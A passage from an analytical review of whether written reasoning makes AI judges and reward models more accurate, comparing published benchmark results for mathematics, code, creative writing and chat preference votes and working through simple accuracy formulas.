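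The paper's headline lead of 8.2% over other reward models is measured against the mean of seven open competitors. Mix-GRM averaged 79.4%, which is 2.9 points above the best of the seven, an older Skywork scalar scorer that averaged 76.5%. The Skywork scorer's average is higher than Mix-GRM's 75.1% after imitation and only 0.4 points below the ordinary reasoning judge after reinforcement learning.

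All four judges in the main experiment write reasoning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not train a verdict-only judge or a scalar scorer on the same 30,000 examples, so their results can't show how much any kind of reasoning improves on an immediate verdict. The closest comparison is with the Qwen3 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar scorer trained on far more data. Mix-GRM scored 91.8% on RewardBench, 1.9 points below Skywork-Reward-V2, and nearly matched it on RM-Bench with 82.7%.

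## Judging mathematics and code

Researchers on all sides expect written reasoning to help more in mathematics and code than elsewhere, because the question determines the right result, and a judge can work it out and choose the answer that matches. The largest gains in comparisons of the same weights with and without reasoning fit this expectation. For example, Wu and colleagues' 8B model judged 75.7% of RM-Bench's mathematics pairs correctly without reasoning and 89.4% with it.

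### Solving the problem and comparing results

Suppose a school buys 24 boxes of 18 pencils and hands out 150. How many pencils are left? In answer A, 24 times 18 is 432, and subtracting 150 leaves 282. In answer B, the product is given as 422, which leaves 272. B's subtraction is correct and its explanation is as clear as A's, so a reader can't detect the multiplication error from the quality of the writing.

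A judge that writes 24 × 18 = 360 + 72 = 432 can subtract 150 and see that A is right. A scalar scorer reads each solution once and must recognise that 422 is the wrong product without writing anything down. It may well manage that for one small multiplication, but the task is harder when the error is in the sixth step of a solution and depends on the five results before it.

A simple model shows how solving ability turns into accuracy. Let s be the probability that the judge settles a problem correctly. On the remaining problems it guesses, and half of its guesses are right:

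accuracy = s + (1 − s)/2.

With s = 0.6, accuracy is 0.6 + 0.2, or 80%. By the same formula, if Wu and colleagues' model guessed whenever it couldn't settle a pair, reasoning raised the share of pairs it settled from about 51% to 79%. A scalar scorer has its own s, the share of pairs in which it recognises the error in a single pass, so reasoning helps only if it settles a larger share.

The model assumes that exactly one answer is right, that the judge never misapplies a correct solution, and that it has no preference between the answers when it fails to solve the problem. The last assumption is the weakest. A judge that makes the same mistake as the wrong answer will choose that answer with confidence. If this happens on a share c of the problems it fails to solve, then

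accuracy = s + (1 − s)(1 − c)/2.

If the judge solves 60% of problems (s = 0.6) and shares the mistake on half of the rest (c = 0.5), its accuracy drops from 80% to 70%. If it shares the mistake on all of the rest, it is right only on the 60% that it solves.

Language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that used one model's answers to mark the answers of others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

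A judge can also copy a mistake from the answer it is grading. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the prompt told the judge to solve the problem independently before grading, but in many cases its solution repeated the exact mistake in the given answer. The remedy was to have the judge solve the problem in a separate prompt, without the candidate answers, and then use its solution as a reference when grading them. Judges have improved a great deal since 2023, but many prompts still show the candidate answers before asking for a solution.

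### The same models as solvers and judges

If the formula is roughly right, judges should be more accurate on problems they can solve. Tan and colleagues had four models answer the JudgeBench questions and also judge pairs of answers to them, using a prompt that asked the judge to answer the question first. The models ranked in the same order on both tasks, from best to worst Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

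The results by subject are less consistent. For the predictions in the table below, s is each model's score as a solver. Since JudgeBench requires the right verdict in both orders of the two responses, the guessing term becomes (1 − s)/4. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Mathematics: solved | Predicted as judge | Actual as judge | Coding: solved | Predicted as judge | Actual as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
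| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 80.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 70.5 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 91.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.9 | 75.9 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 53.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 73.2 | 26.2 |

(The paper lists Llama's 67.9% as solver under reasoning and 63.3% under mathematics. Each figure corresponds to a whole number of questions only if the two change places, so the table uses 67.9% for mathematics.)

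In mathematics, the predictions average 67% and the scores average 69%. Gemini did much better as a judge than as a solver, perhaps because checking a finished solution is often easier than producing one. In coding, the predictions average 80% but the scores average only 50%. Gemini solved almost two thirds of the coding problems, yet judged only about as well as a model guessing independently in each order. The samples are small, but all four models scored more than 20 points below their predictions in coding.

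Tan and colleagues also built a second set of pairs from questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly. Claude's accuracy as a judge was 44.8% on these pairs and 64.3% on the original pairs, which came from GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o's accuracy differed much less, at 53.9% on the new pairs and 56.6% on the original ones. This supports the idea that a judge has particular trouble with questions it can't answer reliably, although the comparison covers all four subjects, not just mathematics and code.

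A judge that can solve a problem may not use its solution when judging. Sun and colleagues found that models misjudged many problems they could solve. An analysis by Lin and colleagues, in which 11 judges marked single answers as right or wrong, suggests the same. On MMLU-Pro, the judges' F1 scores were between 86 and 91 on questions they had answered correctly themselves, and between 33 and 55 on the others.

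Much of that gap comes from how many of the judged answers were correct, so it is weaker evidence for the solving mechanism than it looks. All 11 judges called too many answers correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average, so they did well wherever most answers were correct. Once Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the answer was correct, the link between solving and judging was weak. Putting the judge's own earlier answer in the prompt raised the correlation by 0.35 on average, which suggests that judges don't reliably use what they can work out about a problem unless the prompt includes it.

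How closely judging ability tracks solving ability also depends on the difficulty of the problem. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 14 open models and GPT-4o write and judge solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems, and to questions on general knowledge and logic. On easy problems, better solvers were hardly better judges. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with solving ability, and on hard problems it improved only once solving ability passed a threshold.

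Judges accepted more right answers as problems became easier, but their success at rejecting wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. It depended more on which model wrote the answers, since strong models' mistakes were harder to detect than weak models'. GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful for filtering solutions than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B when strong models wrote the solutions or when problems were very easy or very hard.

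### Why code is different

A judge that has solved a mathematics problem can often check a candidate's solution by comparing the two final numbers. Two correct programs may have hardly a line in common, so a judge that has written its own program still has to work out whether a candidate does the same job. To tell a right program from a wrong one, it has to find an input on which they behave differently and trace what each would do.

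Suppose a judge compares two programs that are meant to return the largest number in a list. One starts with the first number as the largest so far, and the other starts with 0. Both then go through the list and replace that value whenever they find a larger one. On [4, 9, 2], both return 9. On [−3, −1], the first returns −1 and the second returns 0, which isn't in the list. A judge that traces the programs only on positive numbers will miss the error, however carefully it works. This may be why the four models in the table solved so many more coding problems than they could judge correctly.

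Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight models whether single functions were correct (1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions), and even the best model was often wrong.

Writing down intermediate values nevertheless helps when tracing a program, and models trained to reason at length do far better on JudgeBench's coding pairs. With the same prompt, GPT-4o scored 59.5%, o1-preview 85.7% and DeepSeek-R1 92.9%. Of the five scalar scorers that Tan and colleagues tested, four got exactly half of the pairs right and the fifth got 54.8%. Both 8B versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, which are also scalar scorers, later scored above 70%. In Wu and colleagues' same-weights comparison, reasoning also helped on RM-Bench's code pairs, though less than in mathematics.

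### Long and short reasoning on harder programs

The 42 coding pairs in JudgeBench are too few for fine comparisons, and the best judges now get nearly all of them right. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 5,352 pairs built from contest problems. In the code generation task, the judge picks the program that solves the problem. In code repair, it sees a faulty program with its error message and picks the fix that works. In test generation, it picks the test case whose expected output is right. The labels come from unit tests or known outputs.

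Every pair appears in both orders and the two results are averaged, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. General-purpose models were told to write their own solution before choosing, whether or not they had a thinking mode. The benchmark therefore compares long reasoning with short reasoning and with one family of scalar scorers, AceCodeRM.

| Judge | Type | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
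|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-32B | Scalar scorer | 57.8 | 51.5 | 56.6 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Short reasoning | 58.9 | 61.3 | 51.5 | 57.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Short reasoning | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Long reasoning | 67.1 | 69.6 | 66.4 | 67.7 |
| RM-R1-32B | Long reasoning, trained as a judge | 65.8 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 62.6 |
| QwQ-32B | Long reasoning | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
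| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Long reasoning | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |

The judges with long reasoning did clearly better, but many of them are also newer models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B make a closer comparison because both come from the Qwen2.5 series. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B specialises in code and was trained on a large amount of it. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and it still scored 10.5 points higher.

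Training a model to solve problems can improve its judging, even without any training as a judge. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, averaged 64.7%, and three other judges were trained further from that model. AceReason-Nemotron-14B, trained to solve mathematics problems and then coding problems, averaged 73.9%, a gain of about 9 points. DeepCoder-14B, trained to write code, averaged 66.0%. RM-R1-14B, trained to judge, averaged 63.1%, slightly below the model it started from.

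Jiang and colleagues suspect that RM-R1's training data contained too little code. The models trained as judges also used their developers' own prompts, which may account for some of the difference. DeepCoder's gain was small even though it rivals OpenAI's o3-mini at writing solutions to the kind of contest problems in the benchmark, which suggests that coding scores are a poor basis for choosing judges.

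Jiang and colleagues call a pair "hard" when few of the best judges got it right, so scores near 50% on those pairs are largely a result of that definition. On the easy code generation pairs, QwQ-32B scored 99.1% and AceCodeRM-32B 70.3%. On the hard ones, both scored about 49%. The similar scores on hard pairs are weak evidence of whether reasoning helps with difficult code, because selecting pairs this way lowers the scores of the strong judges used to define the category.

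Factors other than correctness affected even judges that reasoned at length. Swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by as much as 14 points. On code generation, 12 judges averaged 79.5% accuracy on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 65.4% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. This could be because Gemini's errors are subtler, which would fit what Zhou and colleagues found about strong models, but differences in format may also contribute. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier research that code judges' verdicts depend on the model, the form of the task and the wording of the prompt.

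### Scoring one program at a time

Reasoning judges do better on *CodeJudgeBench* partly because they see both programs together. When Jiang and colleagues had them score each program separately from 1 to 5, about half of the comparisons were ties. QwQ-32B gave the right program the higher score in 46.1% of pairs and the wrong one in 7.3%. Breaking the ties at random would give it an accuracy of 69.4%, compared with 76.9% when it compared the programs directly.

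*Themis* (2026) found that scalar scorers did better than reasoning judges when scoring code in several programming languages, one answer at a time and without reference solutions. Reasoning judges made poor use of their extra computation and often did worse because scores written as text are coarse. The effect was stronger in judges that proposed their own rubrics. The most competitive existing models were all scalar scorers, and the largest of the new Themis models beat them, including at judging whether the code worked.

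The opposite rankings in *CodeJudgeBench* and *Themis* are therefore compatible. A scalar scorer can score two programs a hundredth of a point apart, while a judge limited to five grades will often give both the same grade. Training data may matter too. AceCodeRM was trained on 89,000 pairs written by GPT-4o, whereas the programs in *CodeJudgeBench* come from newer models whose errors are often subtle. AceCodeRM's weak results on *CodeJudgeBench* don't show how well a scalar scorer with better training data could do.

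### Running the program

A judge that traces a program in writing only approximates what a computer could do exactly by running it. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, reports an experiment in which giving a judge a tool for running code raised its agreement with the correct labels from below 42% to about 72%. Similarly, Sprague and colleagues found that language models solve problems better when an interpreter carries out their plan.

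Running the code doesn't help every judge. *BigCodeArena* (2025) compared judges with and without the results of running each program. Most were more accurate with the results, but the accuracy of InternVL3-78B, a model that takes images as well as text, fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. The judge still has to interpret the output, and one run shows only what the program does with one input. In the earlier example, running both programs on [4, 9, 2] would make them look equally good.

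### Small judges that already have the answer

The experiments in *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) appear to reverse the usual pattern. They tested 16 judges with at most 14 billion parameters on answers by two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the judges. The judge marked each answer as correct or incorrect, either within 10 tokens or after reasoning with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

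On GSM-Plus, a set of altered school mathematics problems, reasoning before judging lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 96.0% to 85.5%. Laddha and colleagues attribute the drop to "reasoning sycophancy", in which the judge followed the student's plausible intermediate steps and accepted a wrong final answer. On WinoGrande, where the task is to work out what a pronoun refers to, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%.

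Both versions of the prompt gave these judges the correct answer and told them to compare the student's final answer with it, ignoring the steps, so the judges didn't need to solve the problem themselves. In mathematics, that usually means checking whether two numbers are the same, which takes little reasoning, and a long chain of thought can introduce mistakes. The experiment is a good reason to use quick verdicts when a reference answer is available. It doesn't test whether reasoning helps a judge find the answer, a harder task that Laddha and colleagues leave for future work.

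The percentages also depend on how many of the students' answers were right. On average, the students were right on about 70% of GSM-Plus and 73% of WinoGrande, so a judge that accepted every answer would score the same. With quick verdicts, Qwen3-4B scored 71.4% on WinoGrande, slightly worse than accepting every answer, before rising to 94.6%.

On GSM-Plus, by contrast, the high share of right answers can make a loss look smaller than it is. Suppose all of Qwen2.5-3B's errors were wrong answers that it accepted. Only 30% of the answers were wrong, so it would have accepted 13% of them with quick verdicts and 48% with reasoning. Zhou and colleagues use a measure that avoids this problem, called balanced accuracy:

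balanced accuracy = (share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected) / 2.

In this hypothetical case, balanced accuracy falls from 93% to 76%, while ordinary accuracy falls by only 10.5 points. A judge that accepts everything always has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Tests that use pairs with exactly one right answer don't have this problem, because a judge can't accept both.

Qwen2.5-3B is also an extreme case. Of the 13 judges that Laddha and colleagues ran both with and without reasoning, seven became less accurate on GSM-Plus with reasoning and six became more accurate. All five judges that scored below 89% without reasoning improved. Seven of the eight that scored above 93% got worse, since they were already so accurate that they had little room to improve and more room to decline.

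The results on GSM-Plus and WinoGrande suggest that both the structure of the task and the judge's ability affect whether reasoning helps, although Laddha and colleagues conclude that only the structure matters. On WinoGrande, reasoning lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 91.6% to 75.5%, while Qwen3-8B scored about 94% with or without reasoning.

### Conditions for a gain

Written reasoning is most likely to improve a verdict in mathematics or code when the judge can solve the problem but can't see the error at a glance. A scalar scorer can reject a wrong answer without checking the mathematics if the format gives the answer away, as in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. When the problem is too hard for the judge, longer reasoning may only lead it to a confident but wrong verdict.

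The judge's solution must also be independent of the answers it is judging. A developer can encourage this by having the judge solve the problem before it sees the answers, though it may still independently make the same mistake as one of them. For code, a correct solution isn't enough, because the judge must also find an input that exposes the fault in the code being judged.

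## Judging chat and creative writing

A judge can check a sum or trace a program, but it has no such test for which of two stories is better. The label only records which story people preferred. Researchers disagree about how written reasoning affects accuracy on these comparisons. Some report that it makes judges less accurate, others that it makes little difference, and others that judges can't predict people's preferences without it.

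### How reasoning could spoil a verdict

Reasoning can make these judgments less accurate, possibly because criteria that are easy to put into words displace the overall impression behind a reader's preference. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that deliberation can lead to worse decisions when the criteria are hard to articulate.

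Fiction may be such a case. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) read 50 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories and vote on them. The winners often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, such as a tyrant queen who defeats her opponents with absurd politeness. Many losers were dry or confusing, but they didn't typically have grammatical errors, which a judge can easily name. One judging prompt they tried lists imagery, tension, pattern, energy and insight. A carefully composed story could win on most of these and still lose to a plainer story with a funnier ending.

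Long reasoning also gives irrelevant points more chances to affect the verdict. In the tuning-fork question from *Reasoning Is Not Free*, the judge criticised the right answer for mentioning the patient's dominant arm. When a judge compares stories, it has no calculated result to outweigh such a point.

Reasoning before judging can also hide disagreement among readers. A chain of thought usually argues for one answer and ends in a firm verdict, even when readers are split. This need not lower pairwise accuracy, because a judge that picks the majority's favourite counts as right even if the majority is narrow.

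The developers of RM-R1 argue the opposite, that writing helps a judge work out what matters for a particular request.

### How disagreement among raters limits accuracy

If 75% of readers prefer the same story in each pair, and the label comes from one reader picked at random, a judge that always picks the majority's favourite will match the label 75% of the time. No judge can do better without knowing something about the reader who supplied the label.

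More generally, let q be the share of readers who prefer the more popular story, and a the share of pairs in which the judge picks that story. Then

expected accuracy = a·q + (1 − a)(1 − q).

Disagreement also shrinks the measured differences between judges. With q = 0.75, when a judge improves from a = 80% to a = 90%, its measured accuracy rises only from 65% to 70%, half the real improvement. A one-point gain from reasoning on such labels could therefore reflect a real gain of two points.

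Collecting more votes on each pair raises the limit. If three readers vote independently and each has a 75% chance of choosing the general favourite, the majority label matches that favourite in about 84% of pairs (0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25).

### The headline result of WritingPreferenceBench

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that models need reasoning to judge matters of taste. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of texts (1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese) in 51 categories, from poetry to product manuals.

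Twenty language models wrote the texts. A filter removed about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative. Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths weren't too different.

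The preferred and rejected texts are only loosely matched in length. In English, the standard deviation of length is three times as large for the preferred texts as for the rejected ones, which couldn't happen if paired texts were nearly equal in length.

Ying and colleagues report 81.8% accuracy for reasoning judges and 52.7% for scalar scorers. They infer that modelling preferences successfully may require intermediate reasoning. The table gives the results behind those two figures, in per cent.

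| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| RM-R1 7B, DeepSeek base | Reasoning | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1 14B, DeepSeek base | Reasoning | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1 7B, Qwen 2.5 base | Reasoning | 81.8 | 73.3 |

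The 52.7% is the mean of all eight scalar results, but the 81.8% is one model's result in one language. The six results for reasoning judges average about 64.6%, which reduces the gap from 29 points to 12. Most of the remaining gap comes from the Qwen version of RM-R1. The other two reasoning judges average 58.1%, slightly less than the scalar scorer RM-Mistral-7B at 59.1%.

The two 7B versions of RM-R1 both reason before they judge, but their scores in English differ by 25 points, so something other than the presence of reasoning must explain the difference. Skill at solving problems probably does not explain it, because the DeepSeek version scored 17 points higher than the Qwen version in mathematics on RM-Bench.

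The published figures also seem to contain mistakes. AceMath-7B, a scorer built for mathematics, and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in all eight genres, which suggests that someone copied a row by accident. The effect on the average is probably small, since the scalar mean would rise only to 54.7% if one of the two had really scored 62.6%, as high as the best scalar scorer. A passage in the discussion is more puzzling. It gives the best bilingual reward model's score as 62.5%, which is the 14B model's English score and well below both results for the Qwen version.

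Ying and colleagues also stress how much each model's accuracy varies between genres. AceMath-7B scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so the genre apparently has only 11 pairs, and 18.2% would be two correct verdicts. Random guessing would get at most two or at least nine of 11 pairs right about 6.5% of the time, so some of the extreme scores may be due to chance.

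*RMGAP* (2026) gives the opposite ranking for writing. It tests 24 reward models on diverse preferences, using 1,097 items with four style-controlled answers each. Generative reward models did much worse in writing than in other areas, while scalar scorers offered the best balance of accuracy and consistency. The best model reached only 70.0% pairwise accuracy. Like WritingPreferenceBench, *RMGAP* compares finished models that were trained differently, so neither ranking isolates the effect of reasoning.

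### General models with and without thinking

Ying and colleagues also had 14 general-purpose models judge the pairs without any training for the task. Their accuracy averaged about 54% and was almost uncorrelated with reasoning capability (r = 0.08). Doubao-1.5-Pro, a model without a thinking mode, scored 68.7% in English, while OpenAI's o3 at high effort scored 48.1%.

This comparison is weak evidence that thinking makes no difference. Ying and colleagues count DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini as standard models, although all three reason at length. Their prompt also asked every model to justify its choice, so even the standard models wrote something about the texts.

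Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) make a more informative comparison in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, using the same model, Qwen3-32B, with thinking on and off. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, covers research reports, scientific surveys and other long texts, and includes 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. The model judged every pair in both orders. Thinking raised its accuracy on creative writing from 61.6% to 63.9% with a plain prompt, and from 60.7% to 63.7% with a rubric added.

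Chen, Dong and colleagues also report how often each judge contradicted itself when they swapped the order of the texts. The numbers of pairs below follow from those rates and the accuracies for the plain prompt.

| Verdicts on the pair | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 141 | 140 |
| Right in one order only | 42 | 56 |
| Wrong in both orders | 80 | 67 |

Thinking did not increase the number of pairs that the model judged correctly in both orders. The gain came from pairs that it had judged wrongly in both orders and now got right in one. Under JudgeBench's rule, which counts contradictory verdicts as wrong, thinking would have made no real difference. Thinking also made the model's verdicts more sensitive to order, whereas Jayarao and colleagues found on RewardBench that it made a small Qwen3 model less sensitive overall, though not in Chat.

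Even so, the experiment provides no evidence that thinking harmed judgments of taste. Across LongJudgeBench's tasks and prompts, thinking lowered Qwen3-32B's average accuracy from 57.6% to 52.5%, but creative writing was one of only two datasets where it helped.

The rubrics in LongJudgeBench offer a test of whether stated criteria crowd out a judge's overall impression. On research reports from one dataset, adding a rubric raised the average accuracy of eight judges (counting Qwen3-32B with and without thinking as two) from 54.8% to 70.8%. On creative writing, the average barely changed, from 57.7% to 57.8%. Six of the eight did slightly worse with the rubric, but none lost more than 1.3 points, and GPT-5.2 gained 4.6.

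### Training judges on readers' votes

LitBench provides the clearest evidence of harm. Fein and colleagues collected 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs from r/WritingPrompts and labelled the story with more upvotes as better. Older stories have had more time to gain votes, so they used only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. They required at least 10 upvotes for each story and a clear gap between the two. They also balanced the pairs by length, so that the preferred story was the longer one about half of the time, down from 65%.

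They then trained three kinds of reward model on the same preferences: scalar scorers, verdict-only judges, and reasoning judges that learned to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1. The best scalar scorer matched the votes on 78% of the test pairs, and the best verdict-only judge did almost as well. The reasoning judge matched them on 72% in the main results and on at most 74% when they varied the model size. The verdict-only judge also compares both stories side by side, so that format can't explain the reasoning judge's lower accuracy.

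Fein and colleagues suggest that reasoning adds "textual noise" to judgments of narrative quality. To look for its source, they compared features of untrained judges' explanations with the accuracy of the verdicts. Judges were 14.8% more accurate when they discussed the plot, but most other features had little relation to accuracy. These results fit the idea that much of the text contributes nothing, but they don't show that the text caused wrong verdicts.

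The training method could also explain the loss. The reasoning judge learned from explanations by GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes on only 70.2% of pairs, less often than the verdict-only model did after training. In the general-purpose experiment by Mahan and colleagues, a reasoning judge trained only to imitate its own successful chains also scored 6.5 points lower than one trained with DPO, a gap about as large as the loss on LitBench. Model size may matter too, since the reasoning judges improved steadily as they got larger and the verdict-only judges did not.

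*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) supports this explanation. Its experiments also use LitBench, but the reasoning judges are trained by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. A 4B model scored 60.0% before training, 60.7% after learning from its own successful chains of thought and 64.7% after imitating a larger model's chains. After reinforcement learning, it scored 83.2%. The reasoning judges also beat verdict-only judges at every size tested.

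This doesn't prove that reasoning improves judgments of taste, for two reasons. First, the verdict-only judges learned by imitation, and this difference in training objective may explain some of their lower accuracy. Second, the labels came from another model, a "gold" judge that agrees with LitBench's reader votes on 79% of pairs. If its errors were independent of the gold judge's errors, a judge that matches the gold judge on 83.2% of pairs would agree with the votes on only about 69%.

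In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used imitation learning to train a reasoning judge that first writes criteria for each prompt, such as atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story, or warmth and brevity for a greeting card. The 8B version scored 80.7% on LitBench, compared with about 78% for the scalar scorer that Fein and colleagues trained. Wei and colleagues credit the criteria, but they did not train a version without them. Their judge also uses Qwen3, a newer base model than Fein and colleagues had, and its training data included another 6,000 examples of short greetings.

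(The labels need some care here. Wei and colleagues describe the test both as agreement with proprietary judges and as agreement with expert annotators. Their scores for six comparison models match those of Fein and colleagues exactly, so the labels are probably the Reddit votes.)

Reddit votes are an imperfect measure of what readers like. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their scalar scorer to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. When 46 crowd workers compared these pairs, they chose the highest-scored story 57% of the time and the lowest-scored one 41%. Readers may have been nearly evenly split on most pairs, or large majorities may have preferred the highest-scored story on some pairs and the lowest-scored one on others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge on LitBench at 73.1%, did no better than chance on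 these new stories.

### Votes on chat answers

Chatbot Arena's votes cover both everyday questions and creative requests. The human-preference part of PPE contains votes from 6,120 people on answers in more than 121 languages. Frick and colleagues found that GPT-4o, the best single judge, agreed with 67.7% of the votes, and Athene-RM-70B, the best scalar scorer, agreed with 66.6%. A combination of several judges agreed with 68.6%. The reasoning judges from J1 and *Beyond Length Scaling* agreed with about 66% of the same votes.

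Scores this close together suggest that disagreement among voters limits accuracy, but they don't show where the limit is. Each pair has only one vote, so the data can't be used to measure how often two people would agree.

Frick and colleagues tested six models with two judging prompts, from the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval benchmarks. In its standard form, the Arena-Hard prompt instructs the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two candidates, while the AlpacaEval prompt requires only a choice. Each row of the table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the same model weights with both prompts. The prompts also differ in wording, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of reasoning.

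| Judge | Votes, choice only | Votes, own answer first | Correctness, choice only | Correctness, own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.1 | 67.7 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.3 | 67.3 | 59 | 68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.8 | 66.5 | 56 | 63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.1 | 65.7 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.3 | 64.3 | 59 | 63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.0 | 63.0 | – | – |

On human votes, three models did better with the prompt that asks for an answer first and three did worse, and the average gain was half a point. On pairs with checkable answers, all three models with published results gained, by 4 to 9 points. Noise in the votes would shrink a benefit but not turn it into a loss, so the lower scores for Llama and Gemini Flash suggest that the longer procedure made their judgments somewhat worse.

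The votes reflect more than taste. About 16% of the prompts are mathematical, and many others are requests for code or contain precise instructions. A user voting on solutions to an equation may simply prefer the correct one. Reasoning could therefore raise the judge's agreement with the votes by improving its mathematics, without helping it predict which style people like.

### Predicting how far raters disagree

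A judge might pick the more popular answer and still badly overestimate its popularity. Ni and colleagues tested this by asking language models to predict what share of annotators would give a particular label. Their five datasets covered hate speech, emotions in online posts and, in HelpSteer2, which of two chatbot answers people found more helpful.

The error is |p − p̂| averaged over all items, where p is the true share of annotators who prefer answer A and p̂ is the predicted share. If three of five annotators prefer A, then p = 0.6. A model that predicts 0.95 correctly identifies the majority's preference but has an error of 0.35 on that item.

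Ni and colleagues tested ordinary chat models with and without a chain of thought, and compared them with DeepSeek-R1 models built on the same base models but trained to reason on problems with definite answers. The table gives the results for HelpSteer2, averaged over five model sizes. The first row covers only items on which annotators were closely divided, and the other rows cover a random sample.

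| Measure | No reasoning | Chain of thought | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted share (lower is better) | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Correlation of predicted and actual disagreement | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.136 |
| F1 for the majority's choice | 0.718 | 0.677 | 0.705 |

An ordinary chain of thought made the models better at recognising disagreement but worse at identifying the majority's choice. The second task is closer to what pairwise accuracy measures. When the prompt included worked examples, a chain of thought still raised the correlation, from 0.098 to 0.139, but barely changed the other two measures. With those examples, the reasoning models did worst at identifying the majority's choice, with an F1 of 0.608.

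Across all five datasets, the reasoning models beat their ordinary counterparts on closely divided items in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons, while adding a chain of thought to an ordinary model helped in 70%. Forcing the reasoning models to think longer did not consistently help.

To find out why, Ni and colleagues read the output for 40 posts where the predictions of DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 differed. In 85% of these, R1's output focused on the annotation guidelines, on the assumption that everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's output took people's different backgrounds into account. The posts came from the hate-speech and emotion data, so the finding may not apply to how R1 judges chat.

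These results support the worry that a single line of argument hides disagreement, but they indicate that the cause is how a model learned to reason. Models trained on mathematics and code may have learned to look for one right answer even where people legitimately differ.

### Separating taste from hidden questions of fact

Much of the apparent benefit of reasoning in chat comes from response pairs that differ in something checkable, such as the planted errors in RM-Bench, the trick answers in Chat Hard, or the answer in the wrong language that breadth reasoning detected. A judge can become more accurate on all of these without getting better at judging matters of taste.

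The evidence that reasoning makes judges less accurate on tests closer to pure taste comes mainly from LitBench, where it applies to modest-sized judges that learned by imitating GPT-4.1. Thinking did not lower Qwen3-32B's accuracy on creative writing, and writing an answer first made some models better at predicting Chatbot Arena votes and others worse. The evidence that judges need reasoning on these tests is no stronger, since it depends heavily on one version of RM-R1. A better test would use reinforcement learning to train the same base model on readers' preferences, once with reasoning and once without, and compare the two on new human votes.

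## Judging refusals and harmful answers

Safety labels differ from opinions about a story, where two readers can disagree without either being wrong. The developer of a language model decides which requests it should refuse, and the better answer is the one that follows that decision. Written reasoning can help a judge work out what a user is requesting, but it can't show which requests a particular developer wants refused unless the judge learned this in training or the prompt states it.

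### Three questions behind one verdict

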